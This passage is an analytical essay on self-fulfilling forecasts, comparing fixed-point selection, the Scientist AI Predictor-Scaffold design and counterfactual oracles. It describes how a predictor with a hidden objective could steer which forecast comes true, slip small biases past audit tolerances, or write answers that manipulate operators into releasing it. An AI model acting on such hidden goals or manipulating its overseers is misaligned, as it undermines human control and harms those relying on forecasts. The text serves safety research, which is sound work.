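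Fernandes rejects Velleman's account, arguing that a belief that would be true if you formed it is justified at most after you form it, and that the account relies on an unexplained ability to believe at will. This is a fair criticism of a theory of belief, but a forecaster can choose what to announce without believing anything at will. It can know g(p) for every p and still have to pick a p to publish. If Fernandes and Grice are right that nobody is entitled to a self-fulfilling belief in advance, that counts against 0.9 and 0.1 equally.

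Expected accuracy does not single out one fixed point either. Epistemic decision theory judges beliefs by their expected accuracy, much as ordinary decision theory judges acts by their expected benefits. Under squared error, it would rule out 0.8, which has an expected error of 0.16, but 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09.

Antill answers that we ought to believe whatever would be best if true. A teacher whose expectations affect her students' results should expect them to do well, because doing well would improve their lives. Antill denies that this is wishful thinking. When the truth depends on the belief, the believer is deciding what will be true, so the reasons an outcome would be good can help settle what is true.

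This advice is attractive for a teacher, but a predictor without goals could not follow it, because it would have to choose its answers by a ranking of outcomes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about training. If developers could specify desirable outcomes and reward the predictions that brought them about, they would essentially be building an agent.

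### Reflective oracles

The reflective oracle, a construction from theoretical computer science, shows that the tie does not come from ignorance. It answers whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is above or below a given number p, where the program may itself consult the oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random when the probability equals p.

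*Reflective Oracles* (2015) uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such oracles exist. This theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that assign each point a set of points instead of just one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restates the proof more simply for an oracle that is reflective on every such question.

A fixed point is guaranteed to exist because the oracle can answer at random. Suppose the dam authority asks the oracle whether the chance of failure is above or below 0.5, and repairs the dam if the answer is "above". Always answering "above" makes the chance 0.2, and always answering "below" makes it 0.8, so both are wrong. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the chance is 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 the oracle may answer at random. This works, although no single announced number would, because the authority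 responds to a random answer rather than a published probability.

The theorem guarantees at least one oracle, but there may be more. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below one half, and outputs 1 if the answer is "above". An oracle that always answers "above" is correct, and so is one that always answers "below". An oracle that answers by tossing a fair coin is also correct, since the probability is then exactly one half. A commenter on *Predictors as Agents*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives this example and notes that no defined procedure selects among the three. Even complete knowledge of the program doesn't determine which oracle is the right one.

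### Whether prediction alone creates an objective

*Predictors as Agents* originally made a stronger claim, that training for accuracy would itself supply the objective. Its example was a system that predicts what a camera in an AI laboratory will record. The staff consult the system about research plans and hiring, so its predictions affect what the camera later records. To be accurate, its prediction has to come true once people have read it, and in a complicated environment there will probably be several predictions that would. *Predictors as Agents* argued that the system would output the one on which it scored best, and would therefore steer events towards whatever was easiest to predict.

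The post gives the example of two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who suspect each other of plotting. Bob looks up what the system predicts about Alice. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. According to the original argument, the system would output whichever outcome was simpler to predict, regardless of the effect on Alice and Bob.

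The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the system predicts story A with probability 0.7 and story B with probability 0.3, and whichever it predicts comes true. Its training data will then contain A and B in the proportions it already predicts. Training improves its account of each story but does not push it to predict B more often, even if B is easier to predict. The author still expected a bias towards simpler fixed points, because the way the model learns would give them more weight.

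Commenters pointed out that the result depends on the training method. A method that tries many random settings and keeps the most accurate would select for predictable outcomes, but one that improves the model in small steps would not necessarily do so. One commenter described an event that has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the oracle reports a probability above 30 per cent, and no chance otherwise. Reports of 90 per cent and zero are both self-consistent, and zero is easier to get right because the outcome is then certain. If a gradual procedure starts evenly split between these reports, the event happens 45 per cent of the time. That is above the threshold, so the procedure moves towards the high report and ends there, at the less predictable outcome. If it started with less than a one-in-three chance of giving the high report, it would end at zero.

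In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered how to get useful work safely from language models by having them predict, for example, what human researchers would write. They observed that historical training data cannot determine how a model will treat its own influence. The model's predictions never affected those data, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for taking its effects into account. When its predictions can affect the outcome, what it does depends on how it generalises.

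Hubinger and colleagues argued that if a model looks for fixed points, it has an incentive to choose a stable and likely outcome, even if its only objective is the accuracy of its current prediction. If asked about share prices, it might predict a fall, and the prediction would cause the fall by leading investors to sell. They considered this dangerous because predictable worlds are not generally good: "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". They did not assume that models will generally maximise accuracy, and thought that maximising some unknown measure instead would be worse.

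The withdrawn argument is therefore a poor reason to expect every predictor to seek predictable outcomes. The five-step argument doesn't depend on that premise. Its claim is that an objective from any source could steer the choice of fixed point, and Heitzig claims only that this is "plausibly" one of the routes by which hidden goals could emerge.

### Influence, bias and goals

Every selection rule affects outcomes, even if nobody chose it for its effects. A rule is biased if, over many questions, it brings about one kind of outcome more often than an even-handed choice would. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, the result matters a lot to each startup's founder, but the rule is unbiased because over many startups it favours neither success nor failure. Selection is goal-directed if the forecaster picks an answer because of the outcome it leads to, and would switch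 to another answer if that one led to the outcome instead.

The startup example shows how bias and goals can differ. Each entry below is the startup's chance of success under a given rule. In the middle column, the founder asks how likely her company is to fail, and readers treat a 0.9 chance of failure as they would a 0.1 chance of success. In the last column, only the baseline changes, to 0.85.

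| Selection rule | Question about success | Question about failure | Question about success, baseline 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the highest self-consistent number | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Update from the baseline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Make success as likely as possible | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Make failure as likely as possible | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A predictor that always announces the highest fixed point favours whichever event the question names. It seems to want the company to succeed when the founder asks about success, but the same rule leads to the company's failure when she asks about failure. A predictor that updates from the baseline gives the same results under both wordings as one that wants the company to fail. The two differ only when the company has a better baseline.

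This weakens the inference from a regular effect to a preference. A regular effect can match what a preference would produce on one set of questions perfectly, then differ from it when circumstances change. The difference matters in practice. If the results come only from updating from the baseline, a designer who dislikes them can solve the problem by changing the starting point. A system that was selecting for failure would have a reason to look for another way to bring it about.

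Defenders of the argument can reply that the founders suffer equally whether the low prediction comes from a simple rule or from a hidden wish for failure. If 1,000 startups like hers each have a baseline of 0.4, updating from the baseline leads to about 100 successes, the same as a wish for failure would, although about 900 were possible. This is a good reason to check any selection rule for bias, even a simple and public one. Heitzig likewise distinguishes two requirements. The system must have nothing left to select, and the rule must treat an event and its opposite alike. Always announcing the highest number meets only the first requirement.

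But the reply doesn't show that a hidden objective is present. When there are several fixed points, such an objective could influence which one the predictor chooses. A biased pattern of choices is some evidence of a hidden objective, but a harmless rule can produce the same pattern.

### How far the choice can reach

A truthful forecaster that chooses among fixed points can change an event's probability by at most the gap between its highest and lowest values across those points, so it has no control over outcomes that are the same at every fixed point. In the startup's packages, the chance that investors fund the next round ranges from 0.10 to 0.95, so a forecaster with a hidden objective about investment could shift that chance by up to 0.85. If the objective were instead for investors to put their money in and lose it, the forecaster could shift the chance by only about 0.08. The chance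 of funding followed by failure is 0.045 if it announces 0.1, about 0.07 if it announces 0.9, and 0.126 if it announces 0.8, so the unstable answer, 0.8, serves that objective best.

When there is only one fixed point, a forecaster that answers correctly has no choice of answer. In the election with g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the only correct answer is 0.6. A forecaster with the objective of getting the candidate elected could announce 0.2, which would alarm supporters into voting and raise the chance of winning to 0.8. But over many such elections, candidates given a 20 per cent chance would win 80 per cent of the time, and a calibration test would show that the forecasts were wrong.

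Small errors leave a little room for steering even here. Suppose the slope of g never exceeds L in absolute value, with L below 1, and auditors overlook residuals up to ε. The announcement can then be at most ε/(1 − L) from the fixed point, so the outcome can shift by at most Lε/(1 − L). With a tolerance of one percentage point, the maximum shift is one point when L is 0.5 and nine points when L is 0.9. The protection weakens as readers react more strongly and the slope approaches 1.

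A system that can decline to answer also has a choice, even when only one forecast would be correct. If the candidate's chance of winning were 0.75 without a forecast and 0.6 with the correct one, the system could choose between those chances by staying silent or answering. Having a single fixed point removes the choice only if the system has to answer, or if someone else decides when it may decline.

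A system may also have more fixed points to choose from when its answers are longer and richer. *Predictors as Agents* says that the set of fixed points in a complex environment is probably very large. It gives the hypothetical example of a predicted speech that would cause its listeners to repeat it and then behave in some extreme but predictable way, though it concedes that such a speech may not exist. The three fixed points in the startup example are therefore little guide to how much freedom a system would have if it wrote whole reports, but nobody has shown that the extreme cases exist.

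Readers may also limit this steering by refusing to act on a forecast of something terrible. Hubinger and colleagues found this only partly reassuring. The forecast only has to look good, and people are not especially good at judging whether they would want a complicated, distant future. A forecast that looks bad can also fulfil itself if each reader does best by going along with it. For example, shareholders may all prefer the price to rise, but anyone who expects it to fall is better off selling.

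Whether a hidden objective could steer the choice also depends on which part of the system makes it. In the Scientist AI design, as Heitzig acknowledges, the Predictor has a single probability for the event under each supposed announcement, so the choice among fixed points arises only in the Scaffold's code. An objective that the network learned in training could then steer the choice only if the code left the choice to the network, or if the network distorted its estimates of g in a way that changed which fixed points the code found.

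## The view that the predictor has one answer and audited code makes the choice

Bengio and colleagues accept that a performative question may have several self-consistent answers and that choosing one affects what happens. They propose keeping the choice out of the part of the system that learns. The Predictor answers only questions that have a single right answer given its data and prior. The Scaffold's code then picks the number to publish, using a rule that people have written down and can check.

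*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design, explains the aim with the example of a footballer. A player on Brazil's team who wants to predict the World Cup correctly can forecast that Brazil will lose and then throw the game, because he gains from being right and can affect the result. Forecasts that people act on will affect some results, so the design tries to remove the predictor's gain from being right.

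### Questions with one right answer

The Predictor takes a statement y and context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its data and prior. The training loss is zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else, so exactly one set of answers minimizes it.

The Predictor must also answer interventional questions, such as how likely the startup is to succeed given do(answer = 0.9). The question supplies the published number, so the Predictor doesn't have to predict which number the system will publish. If the data show how investors react, a well-trained Predictor returns the single value g(p) for each announcement p, and the choice among the three fixed points arises only when the Scaffold has to publish an answer.

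The ban on rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers covers the loss, the procedure that updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. For example, developers could not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out most accurate, because that would favour versions whose forecasts made events easier to predict. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) extends the ban to consequences that the network merely anticipates. Otherwise a network that models its own influence might learn, without any contact with the outside world, to give answers that lower its expected future errors.

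The Predictor still has to learn what follows from a published number, so training may simulate publishing one. During the simulation, the learning algorithm treats the number as a constant. It can correct a wrong estimate of what happens after 0.9 is published, but it can't change the network so that the system publishes a number with different effects.

The results of published forecasts can enter the data for a later training run as ordinary records. This doesn't reward the next Predictor for influencing anything, but the records only cover forecasts that were published. If the system tells 1,000 founders 0.1 and about 100 succeed, the new data will contain good evidence about what follows 0.1 but none about what would have followed 0.9. Heitzig raises the same difficulty for a method that also needs the whole reaction function, since outcomes are observed only for the published answer.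 Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, an earlier overview from LawZero, call accurate answers to such questions an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect results and adding those results to the data. That might teach the Predictor what do() means, but it wouldn't show how this founder's investors would react to a forecast they have never seen.

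### What the Scaffold publishes

The Scaffold looks for a fixed point. In the paper's notation, the published number q must satisfy a consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

If several numbers satisfy this constraint, the choice between them must be made by explicit and audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues list the training loss, calibration on the training data, the residual, fixed test suites and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. They give the example of preferring the solution with the lower predicted probability of a harmful event. If no number satisfies the constraint, the Scaffold can publish one with a residual close to the smallest possible.

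A check called the Guardrail comes last. The designers name a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates its probability both if the Scaffold publishes the chosen number and if it publishes nothing. The Scaffold withholds the number if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.)

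The paper doesn't specify how the Scaffold should search for solutions, but a simple method works for the startup. The Scaffold queries the Predictor about ten possible announcements, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The result is higher than the announcement at 0.05 (0.075), lower from 0.15 to 0.75, higher again at 0.85 (0.855), and lower again at 0.95 (0.933). The curve of g therefore crosses the diagonal three times. Halving each of the three intervals seven times takes 21 more queries and locates the crossings to within 0.001, at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

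The Scaffold then applies its rule. The table shows how four criteria score the three candidates, using the invented funding figures from earlier. The last row shows how uncertain the startup's success is under each answer, in bits, where 1 is the most uncertain. This criterion is one way to apply a suggestion by Fornasiere and colleagues, who would choose an answer without regard to its consequences, for instance by picking the least committal answer about the future.

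| Criterion | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Lowest chance that the startup fails | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Lowest chance that investors fund the next round and the startup then fails | 0.045 | 0.126 | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| Most uncertainty about success | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.8 |

Most of the criteria that Bengio and colleagues accept can't settle the founder's question. The training loss, calibration on past data and test suites all evaluate the Predictor, which is the same whichever number the Scaffold publishes. The residual evaluates the candidates, but it is zero for all three. In practice, errors in the network would make the estimated residuals differ slightly, and code that compared them would select an answer based on those errors. The uncertainty criterion selects the unstable answer, 0.8, and if the designers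 rule that out, 0.1 and 0.9 tie exactly.

That leaves predicted harm, and the result depends on what the designers count as harm. If they count the startup's failure, the Scaffold publishes 0.9. If they count investors losing their money, it publishes 0.1, because hardly anyone invests after a forecast that low. A designer could reasonably choose either event. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the designers and call it a very difficult normative question.

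The procedure is also sensitive to small errors. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the curve of g rises less than half a percentage point above the diagonal. If the Predictor's estimates there were half a point too low, the Scaffold would find only the fixed point at 0.1 and publish it without using the tie-breaking rule. A coarse search that asks only about 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would also detect only the crossing at 0.1. An auditor who read only the tie-breaking rule would miss both problems.

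The paper's safety argument focuses on harms that would require many wrong estimates or very large ones. For this startup, a small error over a narrow range is enough to replace a 90 per cent chance with a 10 per cent one. Large-scale harm would still require many such errors, but each could be much smaller than its effect.

When no fixed point exists, a small difference between residuals can decide which outcome the smallest-residual rule produces. In the dam example, the authority makes repairs only if the published probability of failure reaches 0.5. The residual is smallest at exactly 0.5, where it is 0.3, so the Scaffold publishes 0.5 and the authority repairs the dam. At 0.49 the residual is 0.31, but the authority does nothing and the dam is four times as likely to fail. The paper's rule requires only that the residual be approximately the smallest, so the Scaffold could publish either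 number.

Withholding the forecast also affects the outcome, because the authority leaves the dam alone if it receives no forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their Guardrail relies on silence being the cautious option, and that cases where silence carries risk need separate analysis.

### The founder's question without do()

The founder asked how likely her startup is to succeed, not what would happen if the system published 0.9. The posterior gives a single answer to her question too, which seems to contradict the fact that three answers are self-consistent.

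The plain answer is an average. The Predictor takes the startup's chance under each number the Scaffold might publish and weights it by the probability that the Scaffold publishes that number. If 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely to be published, the Predictor's answer is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. That is a reasonable estimate for someone who doesn't yet know what the founder will hear. But 0.5 is not a fixed point, because if the Scaffold published it, the startup's chance would be 0.42.

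The Predictor's plain answer depends on what it expects the Scaffold to publish. If it assigns probability w to 0.9 being published and 1 − w to 0.1, its answer is 0.1 + 0.8w, which can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it treats every number between 0 and 1 as equally likely to be published, its answer is about 0.46. If it is certain that the Scaffold will publish nothing, its answer is the baseline, 0.4. The posterior is unique only because the prior and the data together determine how likely each publication is. The choice of prior therefore settles part of what the fixed points leave open.

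Bengio and colleagues give an example of consequence-invariance, their formal condition for a predictor to be neutral between outcomes. The example assumes a uniform prior over the published answers. They concede in a footnote that the conclusion depends on this prior, and that a prior with all its probability on one fixed point would also have produced a predictor that meets the condition. For the startup, this suggests that a predictor would count as neutral whether its prior put all its probability on 0.1 or on 0.9.

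How much this matters depends on whether the Scaffold ever publishes the plain answer, and the paper is inconsistent about that. Definition 5.9, which sets up the estimate of harm, assumes the published number solves the consistency constraint, exactly or approximately. Definition 5.11, which describes the guarded system that the safety theorem covers, uses the plain answer, Q(y | x). LawZero's account matches Definition 5.11. In that account, the Scaffold gets a probability from the Predictor and then checks whether releasing it would cause harm.

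The two versions agree on ordinary questions, where publication makes no difference. For the startup, one could publish 0.5 and the other would publish 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. The Guardrail wouldn't stop the 0.5, because the chance of failure would be 0.58 after publication and 0.60 without it. The difference is probably due to loose notation, since the paper elsewhere describes choosing among fixed points. But anyone who builds the system has to pick one version, and only the one that searches for fixed points gives the founder a forecast that is still right after she reads it.

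The plain answer can also become self-consistent if the Predictor's data include the Scaffold's rule. Suppose the rule is to publish the fixed point at which the startup is least likely to fail. The Predictor can then predict that the Scaffold will publish 0.9, so its plain answer is also 0.9. In this case the audited code makes the choice, and the Predictor only forecasts it.

If the rule is instead to publish the plain answer, the reasoning becomes circular. A Predictor that expects the Scaffold to publish 0.1 gives 0.1 as its plain answer, and the Scaffold publishes it, which confirms the expectation. The same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. The prior determines which of the three numbers the founder receives, so an auditor won't find that choice in the Scaffold's code.

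### Answers that depend on other answers

Searching for fixed points one question at a time can also let the prior determine which one is chosen. Suppose the Scaffold handles the questions about the phone maker and the app firm at the same time. Each firm's chance of success is 0.9 if the other's published forecast is high and 0.1 if it is low.

To find fixed points for the phone maker, the Scaffold queries the Predictor about the firm's success given do(answer = p) for various values of p. This supposition sets only the phone maker's forecast, so the Predictor has to predict the app firm's forecast. If it assigns probability 1 to a high forecast, it returns 0.9 for every p, and the Scaffold publishes 0.9, the only fixed point. If the Predictor also assigns probability 1 to a high forecast for the phone maker when queried about the app firm, the app firm gets 0.9 too, and both forecasts are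 correct. If it instead assigns probability 1 to low forecasts, both firms get 0.1, which is also correct.

The Scaffold detects no tie in either case, so its audited tie-breaking rule never runs. Both firms' prospects depend on what the Predictor predicted the Scaffold would publish.

The Scaffold could fix this by testing pairs of announcements together. It would find both self-consistent pairs, and the rule could then choose between them. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten possible announcements for each of twenty linked questions, there are 10²⁰ combinations to test. Someone also has to know which questions are linked.

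### A goal written into the code

A Scaffold that publishes 0.9 because failure counts as harm is choosing an answer for its effect. It therefore fits Fornasiere and colleagues' description of a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Choosing without regard to consequences, as they suggest, would have avoided this. A critic can fairly say that the newer design has moved the goal from the network into the code around it.

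Bengio and colleagues largely agree. They say the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, and they call the guarded system "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They think the danger comes from goals that nobody specified. People can read, debate and change a goal written in code, but they may not notice a preference in a network's weights. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the safety case covers hidden goals in the Predictor but not larger agentic systems built on it.

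This is a good reply to the worry that a hidden objective might pick the fixed point directly. An auditor who has the code, the Predictor and the founder's question can rerun the search and check that the rule gives 0.9. If the system had published 0.1, the auditor would see that it had not followed its rule.

Someone still has to choose the goal of an open rule. Bengio said, when asked who decides what is right and wrong, that this should be a social choice, made democratically if possible. The startup example shows why the choice can't be left to programmers as a technical detail. Counting failure as the harm favours the founder and her staff, while counting investors' losses as the harm protects people who would otherwise have invested. Either rule would pass an audit that checked only whether the code followed its stated criterion.

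A rough definition of harm is also more dangerous in a tie-break than in the Guardrail. The Guardrail uses the definition as a veto, so a flaw in it blocks some harmless answers and lets some harmful ones through. A tie-break uses it to rank the candidates and publishes the one that scores best, even if it scores well only because the definition or the Predictor's estimate missed something. Bengio and colleagues say that their definition of harm need not be perfect, because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis. But preferring the least harmful fixed point puts some optimization pressure on the definition, and they say that a definition able to "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

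Choosing among three candidates creates only slight selection pressure. But twenty unrelated startups have about a million combinations of stable answers, and if the harmful event concerns all the companies together, the Scaffold picks the best-scoring combination. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner's score is due to a mistake.

Designers could reduce this risk by using harm only to rule out answers, then choosing among the remaining ones with a rule that ignores outcomes, such as the one Heitzig proposes for this step. Suppose the harmful event is the startup's failure and the Guardrail's threshold is 1. If the system publishes nothing, the odds of failure are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Publishing 0.1 raises them to 9, an increase of 1.8 in log-odds, so the Scaffold would discard that answer. Publishing 0.8 or 0.9 makes failure less likely than publishing nothing,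 so both remain. The Scaffold could then choose between them by coin toss, and the choice would change the startup's chance of success by only ten percentage points.

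## The view that only questions unaffected by the answer should be asked

On this view, people should ask a powerful predictor only questions whose right answer stays the same whatever it announces. The founder could ask how likely her startup is to succeed if nobody ever reads the forecast, instead of how likely it is to succeed once investors have read it. The answer is the baseline, 0.4. It doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces, so there is only one right answer. The forecaster doesn't have to choose between fixed points, and there is no selection rule to audit.

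### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe how to get such answers even from a dangerous system. They assume that the system maximises its reward, and that it could write at least one thing that would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring the highest reward. Always switching the system off before reading its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate the operators, but also its incentive to be right.

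Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. The operators ask about something a machine can check later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. With some small probability, a random event erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.
4. If no erasure happens, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

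The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when the answer equals the true expected value. The best answer is therefore E(F | erasure), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. This is a single number because an unread answer can't affect F. The oracle must answer before it knows whether an erasure will happen, so people read the same number that the automated system would have scored.

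A manipulative answer works only if someone reads it, and the reward is zero whenever someone does. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram. The actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the predictor has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) adds that the design doesn't need a reward function, because a plain sequence predictor can be counterfactual in the same way. This makes the design easier to combine with proposals such as Scientist AI, which avoid rewarding the predictor for outcomes.

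The protection depends on three conditions. The automated scorer must resist manipulation. The system must have no aims beyond its current answer. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a system with longer-term aims could still have a reason to manipulate the world. Finally, the operators must let the events in question happen even after an answer is erased. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, for example, someone must still test the treatment.

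Erasing one answer in a hundred also means that 10,000 questions give the oracle only 100 outcomes to learn from, and that 100 people get no answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids this by erasing answers only in the system's model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. Everyone then gets an answer, but the system has to predict how people react to a blank screen without having observed one. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which gave them as little information about the current question as a blank screen would.

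### Predicting company profits

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the oracle's forecast is published, a company instead makes 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The oracle, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, receives a company's name, predicts its profit, and learns only from erased answers.

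As erasures accumulated, the squared error on erased answers fell to zero. The error on published answers did not, because the network was learning what companies would earn if nobody saw its forecast. A fully trained network forecasts this unaided profit, and according to the formula, publishing that forecast raises the actual profit to 1.3 times the unaided figure. For the most profitable company, the forecast is 25 and the result is 32.5. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the average squared error on published answers should level off at about 19.

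Suppose a company has an unaided profit of 6. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the profit rises to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If it publishes 7.8 instead, the profit rises to 8.88, so that forecast is also too low. A self-consistent forecast p must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5. No other forecast is self-consistent, because the slope of the reaction is 0.6, and a slope below 1 allows only one fixed point.

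Every company in this experiment has exactly one self-consistent forecast, at 1.75 times its unaided profit, so a forecaster who had to be right after publication would have no choice between correct answers. The counterfactual oracle therefore gives up accuracy on published answers without removing any such choice, and the experiment does not show the design's benefit on questions with several fixed points. On the founder's question, the oracle does remove a choice, because it replaces three self-consistent answers, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with a single answer of 0.4.

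For some questions, publishing an answer changes the numbers but not which answer is correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend these questions for their other design, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers and whose answers people always read. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. Suppose the question is which company will earn the most, and with no answer published the leader would earn 25 and the runner-up 24. If being named raises a company's profit by 2 per cent, naming the runner-up lifts its profit only to 24.48, so the leader is the only correct answer. If being named raises profit by 10 per cent, naming the runner-up lifts its profit to 26.4, so either company is a correct answer.

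### When people ask someone else

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle anticipates this, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

In the startup example, this brings the fixed points back. Suppose there are two counterfactual oracles, and the founder reads one's answer whenever the other's is erased. Each oracle then predicts the startup's chance after investors have read the other's answer. If the answers are p and q, then p is roughly g(q) and q is roughly g(p). When erasures are as rare as one in a thousand, both oracles can correctly answer about 0.1, or both can correctly answer about 0.9. Neither is still predicting a world without forecasts, and the evidence doesn't determine which pair of answers they give.

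Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the imagined world to contain no other AI predictors, or none that anyone listens to. They suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring a model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then ask the model to suppose that number came up. A deceptive system could not influence a truly random draw. But they are generally pessimistic about having a model suppose that people ignore its output. The difficulty grows as forecasting systems become common, because a founder who gets no answer from one can ask another.

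### Two meanings of "counterfactual" in Scientist AI

Researchers in the Scientist AI programme have used the word "counterfactual" for two different questions. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking for the probability of an event assuming that the system's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. A counterfactual oracle answers this question, and in the founder example the answer is 0.4.

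They added that the assumption must not contradict the training data. If the Predictor gives the supposed situation a probability of zero, the conditional probability is undefined and any number counts as correct, which would restore the freedom the question was supposed to remove. Real erasures prevent this because the supposed situation then sometimes happens.

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues cited Armstrong and O'Rourke's work and also wrote about counterfactuals, but described a different question. During training, they would ask the system only how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for various values of q, while acknowledging that it might in fact give another answer. This question assumes that people read q. The replies are points on the reaction function, the same values that the later design obtains by treating a published answer as an intervention. Each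 question has one right answer, but together the answers don't determine which q to publish.

Heitzig cites Fornasiere and colleagues as suggesting that people ask only counterfactual questions, then criticises the simplest version, in which someone deletes the answer. That criticism applies to the 2025 proposal but not to the question Fornasiere and colleagues describe.

### Forecasting each condition separately

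A question can also have a single right answer when everyone reads the answer. Boeken and colleagues achieve this by forecasting the outcome separately for each way people might respond.

In one example, policy makers impose social distancing during an epidemic if the published probability of a large wave of infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. No single probability is correct, since publishing any number above one half prevents the wave and publishing any other number lets it happen. But a forecaster can correctly say that the wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and this stays true whatever policy makers decide after reading it. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several emissions scenarios instead of predicting which scenario will occur.

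This works if the condition, A, separates the forecast, F, from the outcome, Y. Once A is known, the choice of forecast must make no further difference to the outcome:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

The equation holds if the forecast affects the outcome Y only through A and nothing else influences both A and Y. Boeken and colleagues prove that if someone knows only which variables affect which, separation in the causal diagram is also necessary. Without separation, at least one set of probabilities that fits the diagram allows no correct forecast.

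In the startup example, the forecaster would have to condition on effort as well as funding, because the forecast also affects how hard people work. If the forecast affects success only through funding and effort, and each is either high or low, the forecaster can give the founder four probabilities, one for each combination, and none of them changes when investors read them.

She could learn from those four numbers how much funding and effort matter, but not how likely they are. That likelihood still depends on what investors read, so a forecaster who tried to estimate it too would again face a question with several self-consistent answers.

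### Why ordinary scoring fails for conditional forecasts

Even when the correct conditional forecast is unique, a forecaster may score better by reporting something else. Boeken and colleagues give an example with two options, which we can picture as projects with success chances of 0.5 and 0.25. A fund backs whichever project the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster reports both chances correctly, the fund backs the better project and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the better project, the fund backs the worse one and the expected error falls to 0.19. The error falls because the worse project's outcome is easier to predict, and the false figure is never tested because the fund doesn't back the better project.

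They prove that switching to another ordinary scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Their theorem covers any rule under which a wrong forecast on an easy question can score better than the right forecast on a hard one. Squared error is one example. Forecasting 0.1 for an impossible event gets a penalty of 0.01, while correctly forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin gets a penalty of 0.25. Under every such rule, people could react to forecasts in a way that makes the best-scoring forecast wrong even about the condition that actually arises. This happens if accurate forecasts lead people into the hard-to-predict condition and inaccurate ones lead them into the easy one. The theorem holds even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition.

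Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One applies when the reader always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast. The forecaster's score is the benefit the reader actually gets, plus a bonus for accuracy that is smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions. Suppose the fund counts a success as 1 and adds an accuracy bonus of 0.2 × (1 − squared error). Honest reporting scores 0.65 on average, and the misreport scores 0.41. The drawback for a non-agentic predictor is that this method rewards the forecaster for bringing about outcomes that someone prefers.

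The other remedy removes the part of the error that no forecaster could avoid. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is, and a forecaster can shrink it by steering people towards predictable events. Boeken and colleagues score only (p − f)². Since p is unknown, they estimate this from n outcomes that follow the same forecast and condition:

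(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where r is the fraction of those outcomes in which the event happened. The estimate is right on average for any n of at least 2.

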